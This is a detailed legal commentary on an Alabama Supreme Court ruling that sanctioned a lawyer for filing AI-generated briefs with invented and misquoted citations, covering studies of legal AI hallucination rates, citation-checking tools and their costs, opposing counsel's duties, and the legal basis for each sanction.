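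A search engine looks for similar wording or subject matter, so a dissent, a losing party's argument or an overruled case may still match the question as closely as the passage the lawyer needs. Even with the right passage, the model may turn a narrow ruling into a broad one, or attribute to a real case a point from its training. Unless the software copies quotations directly, the model generates them token by token and can alter or add words. If the search finds nothing useful, ordinary grading still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Citing a real case for something it does not support is already common in court. A public tracker that Demir consulted in October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and 933 of them included this error.

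Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, studied eight retrieval systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers broke each answer into claims and counted those that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

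The best system used GPT-5 and a keyword search. At least one claim failed in 20.1% of its answers about the GDPR and 8.3% of those about the civil code. The worst results, 48.3% and 45.8%, came from systems that used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The length of the answers partly explains these rates. Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about the GDPR failed, but its average answer contained about 18 claims.

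Changing only the search method had a large effect, which differed by model. With a search that matches meaning instead of keywords, GPT-5's rates rose to 36.2% and 22.0%, while the older GPT-4's fell from 30.9% to 20.1% and from 15.5% to 9.5%. On a separate set of questions written by legal experts, Das and colleagues found high rates for questions that rested on a false assumption. A lawyer who asks for a case holding something no court has held is asking a similar kind of question. These results are for European legislation, though, and American case law may be easier or harder to search.

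### Measured error rates

The best-known hallucination figures are now old. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models about federal court cases in 2024 and found hallucination rates between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues then tested commercial research tools on more than 200 questions fixed in advance, and checked the answers by hand.

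Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), which gave Westlaw's longer answers as one reason for the difference. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

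The closest measurement to Hall's situation comes from a more recent paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected real court filings that contained invented citations and worked out 92 prompts that would produce similar documents. They gave the prompts to eight ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from late 2025.

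If each citation has the same independent chance of being false, a brief with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and an 87% chance at the higher. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other courts had cited the typical case named by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the typical case named by one GPT-4o version only 105 times. The GPT-4o models still made the fewest errors, although the theory about rare facts predicts that they would make more, so how well a model has learned evidently matters as much as how obscure its cases are.

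Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reporter citation. They did not count invented quotations or misdescribed holdings, so the true error rates are higher. Even so, McCool wrote that most of the authorities in Hall's briefs were misquoted or nonexistent, a far higher error rate than one would expect from the later models in this test.

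Legal research products did well in a recent comparison that used different measures. For its October 2025 report *VLAIR*, the AI testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and a group of practicing lawyers who could not use generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined score that also covered the quality of sources, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

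These scores do not give a hallucination rate, because an inaccurate answer need not contain an invented case. Two details are still relevant to hallucination. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, it reported this but often answered from its training anyway. Scores were also 14 points lower, on average, when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, as the dispute between the Stewarts did.

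Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that vendors could withdraw before Vals AI published its results and that the market leaders were missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that the few existing studies measured different tasks and that each tested particular tools at one point in time. A lawyer therefore cannot conclude from Westlaw's 33% in 2024 and GPT-5.1's 6.57% that the chatbot is safer, because the first figure is the share of answers with any hallucination and the second is the share of citations with an obvious one.

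LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) goes further and calls it foolish to cite the 2024 study against today's products, which it considers far more accurate. The criticism is fair, but there seems to be no newer independent test of the Lexis and Westlaw tools, only a handful of court cases. On April 3, 2026, three weeks before the ruling against Hall, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. Demir reports that in October a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither case yields an error rate, because nobody knows how many sound briefs lawyers prepared with the same tools.

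## How false citations are found, and what checking costs

Bruce's lawyers found the false citations in Hall's opening brief, and the court found those in his reply brief. Both looked up the authorities and read them. McCool does not name the databases they used or mention any citation-checking software.

Bruce's lawyers had to read Hall's authorities anyway to answer them. They reported the failures in three parts of their own brief, next to the arguments each authority was meant to support. They wrote cautiously that they could find "no record, opinion, or other indication" that three supposed Alabama cases existed. They argued that Bruce could not respond to such citations and should not have to.

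The court had to sort through the reply brief alone. McCool's notes on each citation show that it searched for the case by name and opened the page that Hall cited. If these led to different decisions, it worked out what each one was about. It then looked for the quoted words in the named case and, at least once, in other cases. Liu and colleagues point out that nonexistent cases can take the longest to check. A search for a real case ends when someone finds it, but a person looking for *In re Estate of Domhoff* may try other spellings, courts and years before giving up.

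### Five checks on one citation

A lawyer can check a citation by asking five questions in order. Hall's opening brief cited *Ex parte Seabol*, 782 So. 2d 212, 216 (Ala. 2000), which passes the first two.

1. **Does the case exist?** Yes. A decision begins on page 212 of that volume.
2. **Do the name and citation match?** Yes. The decision on that page is *Ex parte Seabol*, and the court and year are also right.
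3. **Is the quotation on the page?** No. Hall's sentence about a fiduciary's "obligation to disclose material facts" is not on page 216. The next step is to search the whole decision, because a real quotation with the wrong page number is only a small mistake. Bruce's lawyers did this and did not find the sentence.
4. **Does the case support the point?** No. Someone has to read the decision to learn that it does not deal with a fiduciary who hid facts.
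5. **Is it still good law?** A later court may have reversed or overruled a decision, so lawyers look it up in a citator, a service that tracks how later cases have treated it. McCool mentions nothing against *Ex parte Seabol*. But the 1999 appeals court ruling that it reversed would fail here, even if a lawyer quoted that ruling perfectly.

The table shows where each of the 35 faulty sources in Hall's briefs would first fail.

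| Question | Error it catches | Example from the briefs | Sources that first fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nonexistent case | *Hughes v. Glover* | 14 |
| 3 | Invented quotation from a real source | *Ex parte Seabol* | 14 |
| 4 | Real source that does not support the point | *Ex parte James*, on school funding | 7 |
| 5 | Outdated or overturned law | None | 0 |

Someone who checked only that the cases existed would therefore have missed more than half of the faulty sources. The fifth question would have mattered even if Hall had quoted everything accurately. Bruce's lawyers pointed out that Professor Dawson's 1933 article discussed an Alabama statute and a tolling rule that were no longer in force.

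### What the software catches

Answering the first two questions requires only a database, and a free one is available. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records, runs CourtListener, a website with a tool that looks up the decision at a given citation. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the tool handles one citation at a time, but programmers can use a related service to check a whole brief.

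Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes how the service scans text for anything that looks like a volume number, a reporter abbreviation and a page number. The service corrects nonstandard abbreviations, then searches for the citation among about 18.1 million in its database. The result is usually "found," "not found" or several possible matches. One request can cover up to 250 citations and about 50 pages of text.

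This would probably have exposed most of the nonexistent cases in Hall's reply brief within minutes. At least five of the nine citations lead to a page partway through a real decision. The service should return "not found" for these, since no decision has that citation. But the citation for *Ex parte United Services Automobile Association* belongs to a custody dispute, so the service should find it. The one for *Deroy v. Estate of Baron* should match several New York cases. The user would have to notice that the names were wrong, because the documentation doesn't describe the service comparing the name in the brief with the name of the decision.

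The service does not check quotations or whether a case supports the point it is cited for. It also does not cover law journals, so it would have skipped both articles Hall apologized for misquoting. For the fifth question, Hicks recommends a commercial citator, which requires a paid subscription. The Free Law Project is still building a free one.

A failed search does not prove a case is invented. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a reviewer's trial of a commercial checker that relies on CourtListener. The checker caught all the citations the reviewer had made up but also rejected some real ones. Some had only a Westlaw number, which CourtListener could not match, and others had abbreviated names that the software treated as mismatches.

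In September 2026 the legal technology company Filevine launched a tool that looks for altered quotations and misdescribed cases as well as invented citations, along with a citator. Its chief executive claims that the citator is at least as good as the leading ones from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite* (2026), but there seems to be no independent test of this. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) announced a free checker that takes about eight minutes per document. Its developers tried it on 26 real filings with false citations, but the announcement does not give the number it caught.

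The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested how well AI models check citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 mostly wrong AI-generated statements about what particular cases had decided, and set aside 390 of the 1,300 items for the test. The table shows the results for the two strongest systems, and for one of them without search tools.

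| System | Errors it found | Flagged passages that were really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, with search | 62.8% | 76.1% |

At these rates, GPT-5 with search would find about eight of the errors in a brief that had ten, and would raise about twelve false alarms. Claude Code would find six and raise two false alarms. A lawyer checking a draft might prefer GPT-5, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed error could lead to sanctions. Neither is good enough to replace a person, though newer models may do better.

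With search, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations, even though the researchers had changed only one or two words in each. Hall's quotations should be easier to catch, because many were entirely invented. GPT-5 also caught 83.2% of the misdescribed holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong pinpoint pages, largely because free databases often lack the printed page numbers. It wrongly flagged a quarter of the 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Full briefs would be harder to check, because half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000.

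The test also turned up more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report that one brief cited volume 216 of a reporter instead of volume 276. A wrong citation is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a lawyer used AI.

No court appears to screen filings automatically for false citations yet. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could explore doing so, and mention that Stanford and Los Angeles County have introduced AI tools that look for defects in default judgments, which are rulings against a party who never responded. Automatic screening might have stopped Hall's opening brief before Bruce paid anyone to answer it. But with error rates like those in the test, a court would need staff to review each warning before rejecting a filing. For now,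 courts put the responsibility on the filer. Shirley Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit recently adopted a rule requiring a human to review every filing that uses AI.

### What checking costs

Bruce's lawyers estimated $17,200 for answering the false authorities, or about $1,150 for each of the 15 faulty sources in the opening brief. McCool does not give the hours or the hourly rate, or say whether the estimate included the show-cause hearing. Hall could have checked the same sources for much less before he filed, because he would only have had to find that a case was missing and delete it. Bruce's lawyers also had to explain the problem to the court and answer the argument.

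Checking can cost much more when false citations cast doubt on a lawyer's earlier work. In 2025, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow over five citations that ChatGPT had made up. Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, to check all case citations in filings that involved the five lawyers who had signed the motion. The review went back to April 2023 and covered the federal courts in Alabama and the appeals court above them. According to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers*, 28 lawyers reviewed more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other incorrect case references.

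The article does not report the audit's price. At ten minutes per citation, the audit would have taken 400 hours. The result is good evidence that the lawyers did not regularly cite nonexistent cases, but the article does not report whether the reviewers also checked that each case supported the point it was cited for.

Checking is harder for people who cannot afford a lawyer or a legal database. Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 for a single search, and that free collections are incomplete. In Canada, however, a nonprofit database gives free access to judgments from all the country's courts, and a tribunal there remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only a simple search. Hall probably had database access, since his own footnote mentioned "standard legal databases."

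### Who pays when the filer does not check

False citations usually burden the opposing party first. Justice Mendheim wrote that Bruce and his lawyers had borne the brunt of the hardship. Besides the expense, he thought Hall's conduct had surely added to the stress of a lawsuit within a family and might have kept Bruce's lawyer from helping another client. McCool agreed but insisted that the court had also lost a great deal of time. The $17,200 compensated Bruce for his legal costs but did not cover the hours that the justices and their staff spent on the reply brief.

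McCool also quoted the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which had recently complained that two lawyers' fake cases and false statements of fact forced it to verify each citation in their briefs. The judges added that they would have to check everything the two lawyers wrote in future. The lawyers' clients would suffer too, because the court now viewed their cases with skepticism.

McCool took a broader list of harms from Anna Manasco, the judge in the Butler Snow case. Manasco had drawn on *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 ruling from New York about cases invented by ChatGPT. Clients may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Other people's cases wait while the court investigates. Invented opinions can damage the reputations of the judges and courts named as their authors, and of parties accused of things that never happened. They also make the public more cynical about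 lawyers and courts. A future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real.

Several of these harms appear in Hall's briefs. He attributed six of his 14 nonexistent cases to the Alabama Supreme Court, the court to which he submitted the briefs. A reader who trusted his account of the invented United Services Automobile Association case could have concluded that the insurer had once tricked someone into suing too late. Mendheim thought Hall's clients would apparently have done better representing themselves.

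### Whether the other side must check and report

Mendheim called the opposing lawyer the "first gatekeeper" against this kind of misconduct. He was describing what happens in practice, and neither he nor McCool wrote that Bruce's lawyers had a duty to check Hall's citations.

In May, Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) invited comments until July 10 on a draft opinion. The draft addresses whether competence and diligence require a lawyer to look for misstatements of law or fact in an opponent's filing and tell the court about them. It also addresses when a lawyer who has reliable information about an opponent's AI-generated misstatements must report that opponent to the bar.

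There seems to have been no decision on the draft by early December 2026. The draft would normally go through the same steps as an earlier opinion on replying to all recipients of an email. According to the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1897* (2022), the bar's ethics committee voted in May 2022 to send that opinion to the bar's council, which approved it 67 to 4 in June. The Supreme Court of Virginia adopted it in September.

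Elsewhere, lawyers disagree about whether existing rules require them to check an opponent's citations. California requires lawyers to report another lawyer when they know of credible evidence of dishonesty or of reckless or intentional misrepresentation. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* concedes that this rule does not expressly require anyone to check an opponent's citations, but argues that the state's rules as a whole imply that lawyers should. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* says that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no duty to look for it.

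The disagreement matters because a duty that applies only when a lawyer knows a citation is false gives the lawyer a reason not to check. But a duty to check would make one client pay for reviewing the other side's work, even when every citation is real. The cost would often be small, since a competent lawyer already reads the main cases an opponent relies on, and exposing a fake one helps the lawyer's own client. Bruce's lawyers caught the problems in the opening brief without any special rule.

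Such a duty is harder to apply to the reply brief. Bruce's lawyers had no further brief to write, so they had little reason to study Hall's new citations and would have needed a separate filing, such as a motion, to report them.

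## The rules the court used and the sanctions it imposed

The rules that McCool applied to Hall cover what a brief must contain and what a court may do about an appeal with no legal basis. They are general rules, and none mentions AI. McCool reasoned that an argument must cite authority, that invented authority does not count, and that an appeal argued this way is frivolous, so the court could dismiss it and make Hall pay. He also relied on the court's inherent authority, its power to manage its proceedings apart from any written rule.

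### From false citations to dismissal

The reasoning starts with Rule 28(a)(10) of the Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure, which requires an appellant's argument to cite authority and each citation to give the specific page that relates to the point. A lawyer can therefore break the rule even with a real case, as Hall did when he cited page 84 of a decision that ends on page 82. McCool did not need that error to conclude that fabricated authorities cannot support an argument, that the grandchildren had not filed even a minimally adequate brief, and that the court therefore had "nothing to review."

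That conclusion is slightly stronger than his own findings. He wrote that most, not all, of the authorities were misquoted or nonexistent, and he found the principle Hall wanted in both *Kelly* and *Parker*. Justice Sellers was also able to review the case and found no error by the circuit court. Still, the court had no duty to build an argument for the grandchildren from the few usable citations.

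Rule 28(a)(10) does not set a penalty. The precedents McCool cited allow the court to disregard an unsupported argument, but the court needed another rule to dismiss the appeal. Justice Cook pointed out that the court would normally affirm the judgment after disregarding such an argument, and he was first inclined to do that here. He considers dismissal a particularly strong sanction that the court should use sparingly.

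It used *Rule 2. Penalties for noncompliance with these rules; suspension of rules* in the Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure. Under part (a)(2), an appellate court may dismiss an appeal on any of four grounds:

- The appellant does not file a brief on time.
- The appeal is frivolous under Rule 38.
- The appellant obviously fails to pursue the appeal.
- A party fails to comply substantially with the appellate rules.

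McCool quoted the second and fourth grounds in a footnote but left out a condition attached to the fourth. Before dismissing an appeal for substantial noncompliance, the court must notify the party of the deficiency. It may dismiss only if the party fails to correct it before the case goes to the judges for decision, or by a deadline the court sets.

The court probably did not meet this condition. The show-cause order told Hall what was wrong with the briefs, but McCool mentions no deadline for correcting them, and the court refused Drinkard's request to file new ones. The rule sets no such condition for dismissing a frivolous appeal, so frivolousness is the safer ground for the dismissal. It is also the only ground Justice Mendheim cited when he agreed to dismiss.

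### Whether a bad brief makes an appeal frivolous

Under Rule 38 of the Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure, an appellate court that finds a civil appeal frivolous "may award just damages and single or double costs to the appellee." The court can do this on its own initiative. The rule does not define "frivolous," so McCool used the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*: lacking a legal basis or legal merit.

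Courts have often called an appeal frivolous when it could not succeed however well a lawyer argued it. In *RMP, Inc. v. Arledge* (1982), Justice Embry found an appeal frivolous because even a very inexperienced lawyer could see that it would never lead to a reversal. To apply that test here, the court would have had to work through Laurie and Mark's arguments about trusts, concealment and time limits, which the main opinion does not do. McCool instead reasoned that an appeal can also be frivolous because of the way a party presents it, and that Hall's misquoted and nonexistent authorities had left this one without any legal basis.

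His example was the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals' *Johnson v. Ives* (2016). Kenneth Johnson's lawyer had filed a brief whose main sections, from the statement of the case to the signature, took up two pages. The brief did not explain what kind of case it concerned or what had happened in the case. Its whole argument was one sentence, in capital letters, asserting that the circuit court had jurisdiction. The judges wrote that they had seldom, if ever, seen a brief that so completely failed to comply with Rule 28.

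But the judges in *Johnson* gave a second reason for calling the appeal frivolous. Johnson was trying to change a settlement nearly six years after the case had ended, and the trial court clearly no longer had the power to do that. His appeal would have failed even with an excellent brief, so the judges never had to decide whether a terrible brief would have been enough by itself to make it frivolous. McCool mentioned both reasons, but he used the case to show that the way an appeal is presented can make it frivolous. The judges in *Johnson* also affirmed the trial court's order instead of dismissing the appeal, and they sat on a lower court, whose decisions do not bind the Alabama Supreme Court.

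The Supreme Court of Alabama's *McAnnally v. Levco, Inc.* (1984), which McCool did not cite, may be a better precedent. The appellant there had filed no brief, and the justices wrote that they had no choice but to call the appeal frivolous. They did not ask whether a good brief could have won. If a missing brief can make an appeal frivolous, the same reasoning could fairly easily extend to a brief with almost no real authority in it. The cases differ, though, because Hall did try to pursue the appeal, and *McAnnally* rests on the appellant's failure to do so.

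In *Pirri v. Cheek* (2021), the Federal Circuit similarly sanctioned a plaintiff and his lawyer for an appeal that was "frivolous as argued." The lawyer had distorted the reasons for the lower court's judgment and misrepresented the record.

The committee that drafted Alabama's rule wanted it to be broader than the old one, which applied only to appeals brought for delay, and commented that the new rule would cover appeals brought "for any frivolous reason." That phrase suggests a wide reading, but it concerns why someone appeals, not how well the lawyer argues. McCool's reading is reasonable, since an appellate court decides a case largely on the arguments it receives. But *Johnson* supports only part of that reading, and the court went further than *Johnson* did by dismissing the appeal.

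### Why the court did not decide what Hall intended

McCool did not decide whether Hall was telling the truth when he denied any ill intent. He acknowledged that lawyers include such citations with "varying mental states," but held that the result is the same whether they act intentionally, recklessly or negligently, because the other side and the court waste the same time and money.

Rule 38 works well for compensation because it does not require a court to find bad intent before it awards damages, and Bruce's lawyers had to do the same work whether Hall had lied or had simply not checked. Contempt would have been harder to establish. Under Rule 48 of the Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure, an appellate court may hold a lawyer in contempt only for willfully breaking an important requirement. The court used Rule 38 and its inherent authority instead, so it did not have to decide what Hall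 knew when he filed the briefs.

The court's severity reflected how badly Hall had behaved as well as the harm he caused, although the justices did not decide whether he had been dishonest or careless. McCool justified the dismissal by the "particularly egregious facts" of the case. Cook agreed to it because Hall had cited more invented cases after Bruce's lawyers warned him and after he had apologized. Those reasons concern Hall's fault more than the harm to Bruce, since a first brief with just as many false citations might have cost Bruce as much to answer.

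### What inherent authority adds

McCool cited the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Ex Parte Segrest* (1998) for the court's inherent authority. In that case, the justices reasoned that the state constitution gives courts the power to decide cases, which includes the power to conduct proceedings "in an efficient and effective manner."

The case began with a hearing in October 1996 over unpaid child support. Thomas Rountree, a lawyer, had written to the court offering to represent the father if it postponed the hearing for three to four weeks. The judge had not seen the letter and postponed the hearing for only five days. Rountree told the father and the other side's lawyer that he would not attend, but he did not tell the judge, who cited him for contempt. Rountree argued that the judge had no power over him because he had never formally entered the case. The justices disagreed, holding that a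 court can bring contempt proceedings against anyone who significantly interferes with its work.

*Segrest* leaves little doubt that the court had power over Hall, who had signed and filed the briefs. It gives less guidance on how the court could sanction him, because the justices in that case were deciding whether a judge could hold contempt proceedings, not which penalties a court may devise.

### The four sanctions

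McCool first explained Rule 38 and the court's inherent authority, then listed the sanctions together without giving a separate basis for each. The table lists the most likely basis for each sanction and the justices' objections.

| Sanction | Most likely basis | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| $17,200 to Bruce | Rule 38, as "just damages" | None |
| Double costs to the court | Inherent authority, since Rule 38 covers only payments to the appellee | Mendheim knew of no Alabama law that allows it |
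| Co-signature requirement | Inherent authority | Mendheim and Cook noted that it has no end date |
| Referral to the State Bar | McCool cited no specific power | None |

Sellers did not discuss these sanctions one by one. He wrote that he agreed "in large part" with Mendheim's concerns.

#### The payment to Bruce

The $17,200 fits Rule 38 best, because it went to the appellee and compensated him for a loss. The order credited the money Hall had already paid, so he owed nothing more under it.

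The sum is much larger than the two Rule 38 awards McCool cited for comparison, and than the one in *Johnson*.

| Case | Year | Award | Who had to pay | Result of the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Ives* | 2016 | $1,500 | The appellant's lawyer | Affirmed |
| *Guthrie v. Fanning* | 2020 | $3,495 | The appellant | Affirmed |
| *Powers v. Chadwell Homes* | 2024 | $7,070.54 | The appellants | Affirmed |
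| *Ibach v. Stewart* | 2026 | $17,200 | The appellants' lawyer | Dismissed |

The $7,070.54 award comes from the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Anthony Powers and Gweneth Powers v. Chadwell Homes, LLC*. The Powerses had apparently paid only $400 on a $129,900 home loan since 2009, and they refused to leave the house after the lender foreclosed in 2022. Their brief was nearly incoherent and repeated arguments that courts had rejected in earlier lawsuits. McCool cites the company as "Chandler Homes" and dates the decision to 2012, but the court issued it on September 20, 2024. These are ordinary slips, because the decision exists and supports the point he cited it for. On the first page of the *Ibach* opinion, the court invites readers to report such errors before the final version is printed.

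The $3,495 award is from 2020. According to FindLaw's *Winston Guthrie v. David Ray Fanning*, Guthrie had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing Fanning's son, and he later sued Fanning over a complaint about a harassing letter. He represented himself on appeal. His brief did not cite the record, and it cited legal authority only on the standard for reviewing a summary judgment. The justices found that he had appealed mainly to harass Fanning.

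Hall's $17,200 payment was about two and a half times the Powers award and nearly five times the $3,495 Guthrie award. The Guthrie comparison understates the difference, because that award covered all of Fanning's legal work on the appeal, including reading the transcript and writing his brief, while Hall's payment covered only the response to the fabricated authorities. The amounts mostly reflect how much work each appellee's lawyers did and what they charged, not how serious the justices thought the misconduct was.

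The Powerses and Guthrie also had to pay the money themselves. Rule 38 specifies who receives damages but not who pays them, so neither award shows that a court may make a lawyer pay. *Johnson* is better support for that, because the judges ordered the lawyer to pay the $1,500 and barred him from charging it to his client.

The Alabama Litigation Accountability Act was another possible basis for making Hall pay. Justice Sellers quoted it in the opinions he wrote in *Powers* and *Guthrie*. The Act allows courts to charge legal fees to "any attorney or party, or both," including when someone unnecessarily prolongs a case through improper conduct, which describes Hall's briefs well. McCool mentioned the Act only when describing *Guthrie* and did not apply it to Hall. The choice of legal basis made little practical difference here because Hall had offered to pay and had conceded that sanctions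 were appropriate.

#### Double costs to the court

The second sanction has the weakest legal basis. McCool ordered Hall to pay double the costs payable to the Supreme Court, meaning charges such as court fees, not lawyers' bills. He did not give the amount.

Mendheim objected that Rule 38 allows double costs "to the appellee." He reasoned that an appellant who brings a frivolous appeal harms the appellee, so the extra money should go to the appellee. He knew of no Alabama law that let the court collect double costs for itself, and he could not see what inherent authority would support such a penalty.

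The other sources mostly support Mendheim. When the Supreme Court of Alabama (1979) found an appeal over the sale of jointly owned land frivolous, it awarded double costs to the appellee. The federal rule, as printed in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 38*, also provides for payment to the appellee. Under *Rule 35. Costs* in the Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure, the appellant normally pays the costs when a court dismisses an appeal, but the court may order otherwise. That exception may allow the court to make Hall pay the ordinary costs instead of his clients, but the rule does not mention doubling them.

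Mendheim also cited a state law that limits certain fines for contempt to $100. That limit might have applied if the court had found that Hall willfully broke its rules, and it would be odd for the court to have unlimited power to fine him for its own benefit without such a finding. McCool wrote a special concurrence to answer Mendheim but did not respond to this objection.

The amount is probably small. The committee that wrote Rule 38 described the costs payable to an appellate court as "typically minor," and expected double costs to be significant mainly because an appellant pays to prepare the trial record. Still, the court was ordering a lawyer to pay it more than the normal charge, and a court should be able to identify the law that allows such an order.

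#### The co-signature requirement

The second lawyer who signs Hall's filings must be in good standing with the State Bar, and the signature must comply with *Rule 25A. Signing briefs, motions, and other papers; representations to court* (2005) of the Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure. Normally, one lawyer's signature is enough.

Rule 25A gives the second signature some force. A lawyer who presents a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it supports the issues in the brief, and that the record supports the facts. A co-signer who did not check Hall's citations would therefore be taking a risk. But the rule does not authorize a court to require a second signature as a penalty. In a comment on the rule, the court noted that the rule does not specifically provide for sanctions and referred readers to Rules 2 and 48. The requirement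 therefore has to rest on the court's inherent authority.

Mendheim accepted that the court had the power to impose the restriction, but he was concerned that it has no time limit and no condition Hall could meet to end it. He thought the State Bar's disciplinary process would be a better place to settle the question, and suggested amending Rule 25A so that lawyers know in advance what conduct could lead to restrictions on their right to practice before the court.

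Cook would also have preferred to give the requirement an end date or a condition for ending it, such as Hall doing whatever the State Bar asked of him. He voted for it anyway, noting that Hall can ask the court to lift it at an appropriate time. This makes the missing end date less serious, but Hall would have to persuade the justices without knowing what they want to see.

A requirement like this is easier to defend than double costs, even if Hall was only careless. It mainly makes another lawyer responsible for what he files, which is useful whatever caused the false citations. It is also narrow, since it applies only in the Supreme Court and he can still file alone in Alabama's trial courts and other appeals courts. How much it burdens him depends on how often he has cases in the Supreme Court, which McCool doesn't say.

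#### The referral to the State Bar

The court did not decide that Hall had broken any of the state's rules of professional conduct, or specify which ones it had in mind.

Although Hall had already reported himself, Mendheim defended the referral, arguing that the misuse of AI has become common enough that courts should notify the Bar themselves, whether or not anyone else has. He encouraged other judges to do the same, except when a lawyer made a mistake, explained it satisfactorily and promptly corrected it. Hall would not have qualified for that exception, given what he did in the reply brief.

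### The dispute over tone and impartiality

Mendheim and Sellers also worried that the court might appear to have taken Hall's conduct personally. Mendheim objected to what he called "more aggressive language" in the main opinion, especially the statement that Hall had "monopolized an inordinate amount of this Court's resources." He agreed that the court had spent more time than usual on the briefs, but he warned against giving the impression that the justices felt seriously disrespected.

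Sellers was concerned about the show-cause order and the justices' comments at the hearing as well as the opinion's tone. He thought the impression they left might raise doubts about the court's future impartiality. McCool does not quote the comments from the hearing, so readers cannot judge that part of the criticism from the opinion.

Mendheim pointed to part (f) of *Rule 70A. Contempt in civil cases* in the Alabama Rules of Civil Procedure. Another judge must usually hear a contempt case if the accused person has shown gross disrespect toward the judge or attacked the judge's character, or if the judge may have contributed to the conduct or been involved in it. The rule guards against bias, since a judge who feels insulted may find it hard to decide fairly whether to punish the insult.

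McCool replied that the language was stern but true, and not hostile or personal. He thought it was, if anything, milder than what many other courts had written about invented citations, such as the Sixth Circuit's statement that two lawyers had "brought the profession into disrepute." He also argued that Rule 70A did not apply, because it covers only contempt proceedings. The court had ordered Hall to explain why it should not sanction him under Rule 38 and its inherent authority, and the main opinion never uses the word "contempt."

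McCool is right about the scope of Rule 70A(f). Mendheim described it as a rule about when a trial judge must step aside from a contempt case, and he seems to have cited it as a comparison. Hall's briefs misused the court's time, but nothing in McCool's account suggests that Hall insulted any of the justices.

The comparison still has some force. *Segrest*, the case McCool cited for inherent power, was itself a contempt case. The justices ordered the trial judge to hand the matter to someone else under Rule 70A(f) because he had been involved in the events and would probably be a witness, not because anyone had insulted him. That reason doesn't apply to Hall's case, but the outcome shows that a court's power to punish interference can come with limits on who uses it. A court that punishes similar conduct without calling it contempt avoids those limits. Hall did have some of the usual protections,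 including notice, a hearing and his own lawyer.

McCool's answer about contempt also does not fully address Sellers's concern about how the court would treat Hall in later cases. The Alabama Judicial Inquiry Commission, which advises judges on ethics, told one judge that finding a lawyer in contempt does not by itself disqualify the judge from hearing that lawyer's other cases. Disqualification would require additional facts that create a reasonable question about the judge's impartiality, and the judge who asked had said that he felt no animosity. The sanctions alone should therefore not prevent the justices from hearing Hall's future cases. To have a justice step aside, Hall would need something more, such as the comments that troubled Sellers.

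## Whether clients should lose an appeal over their lawyer's conduct

Hall had to pay the money himself, but Laurie and Mark lost their appeal. Nothing in McCool's account suggests that they knew about the false citations, and Hall accepted sole responsibility for them at the hearing. The main opinion never discusses whether the clients were at fault, although it quotes a warning that invented citations can harm a lawyer's own client.

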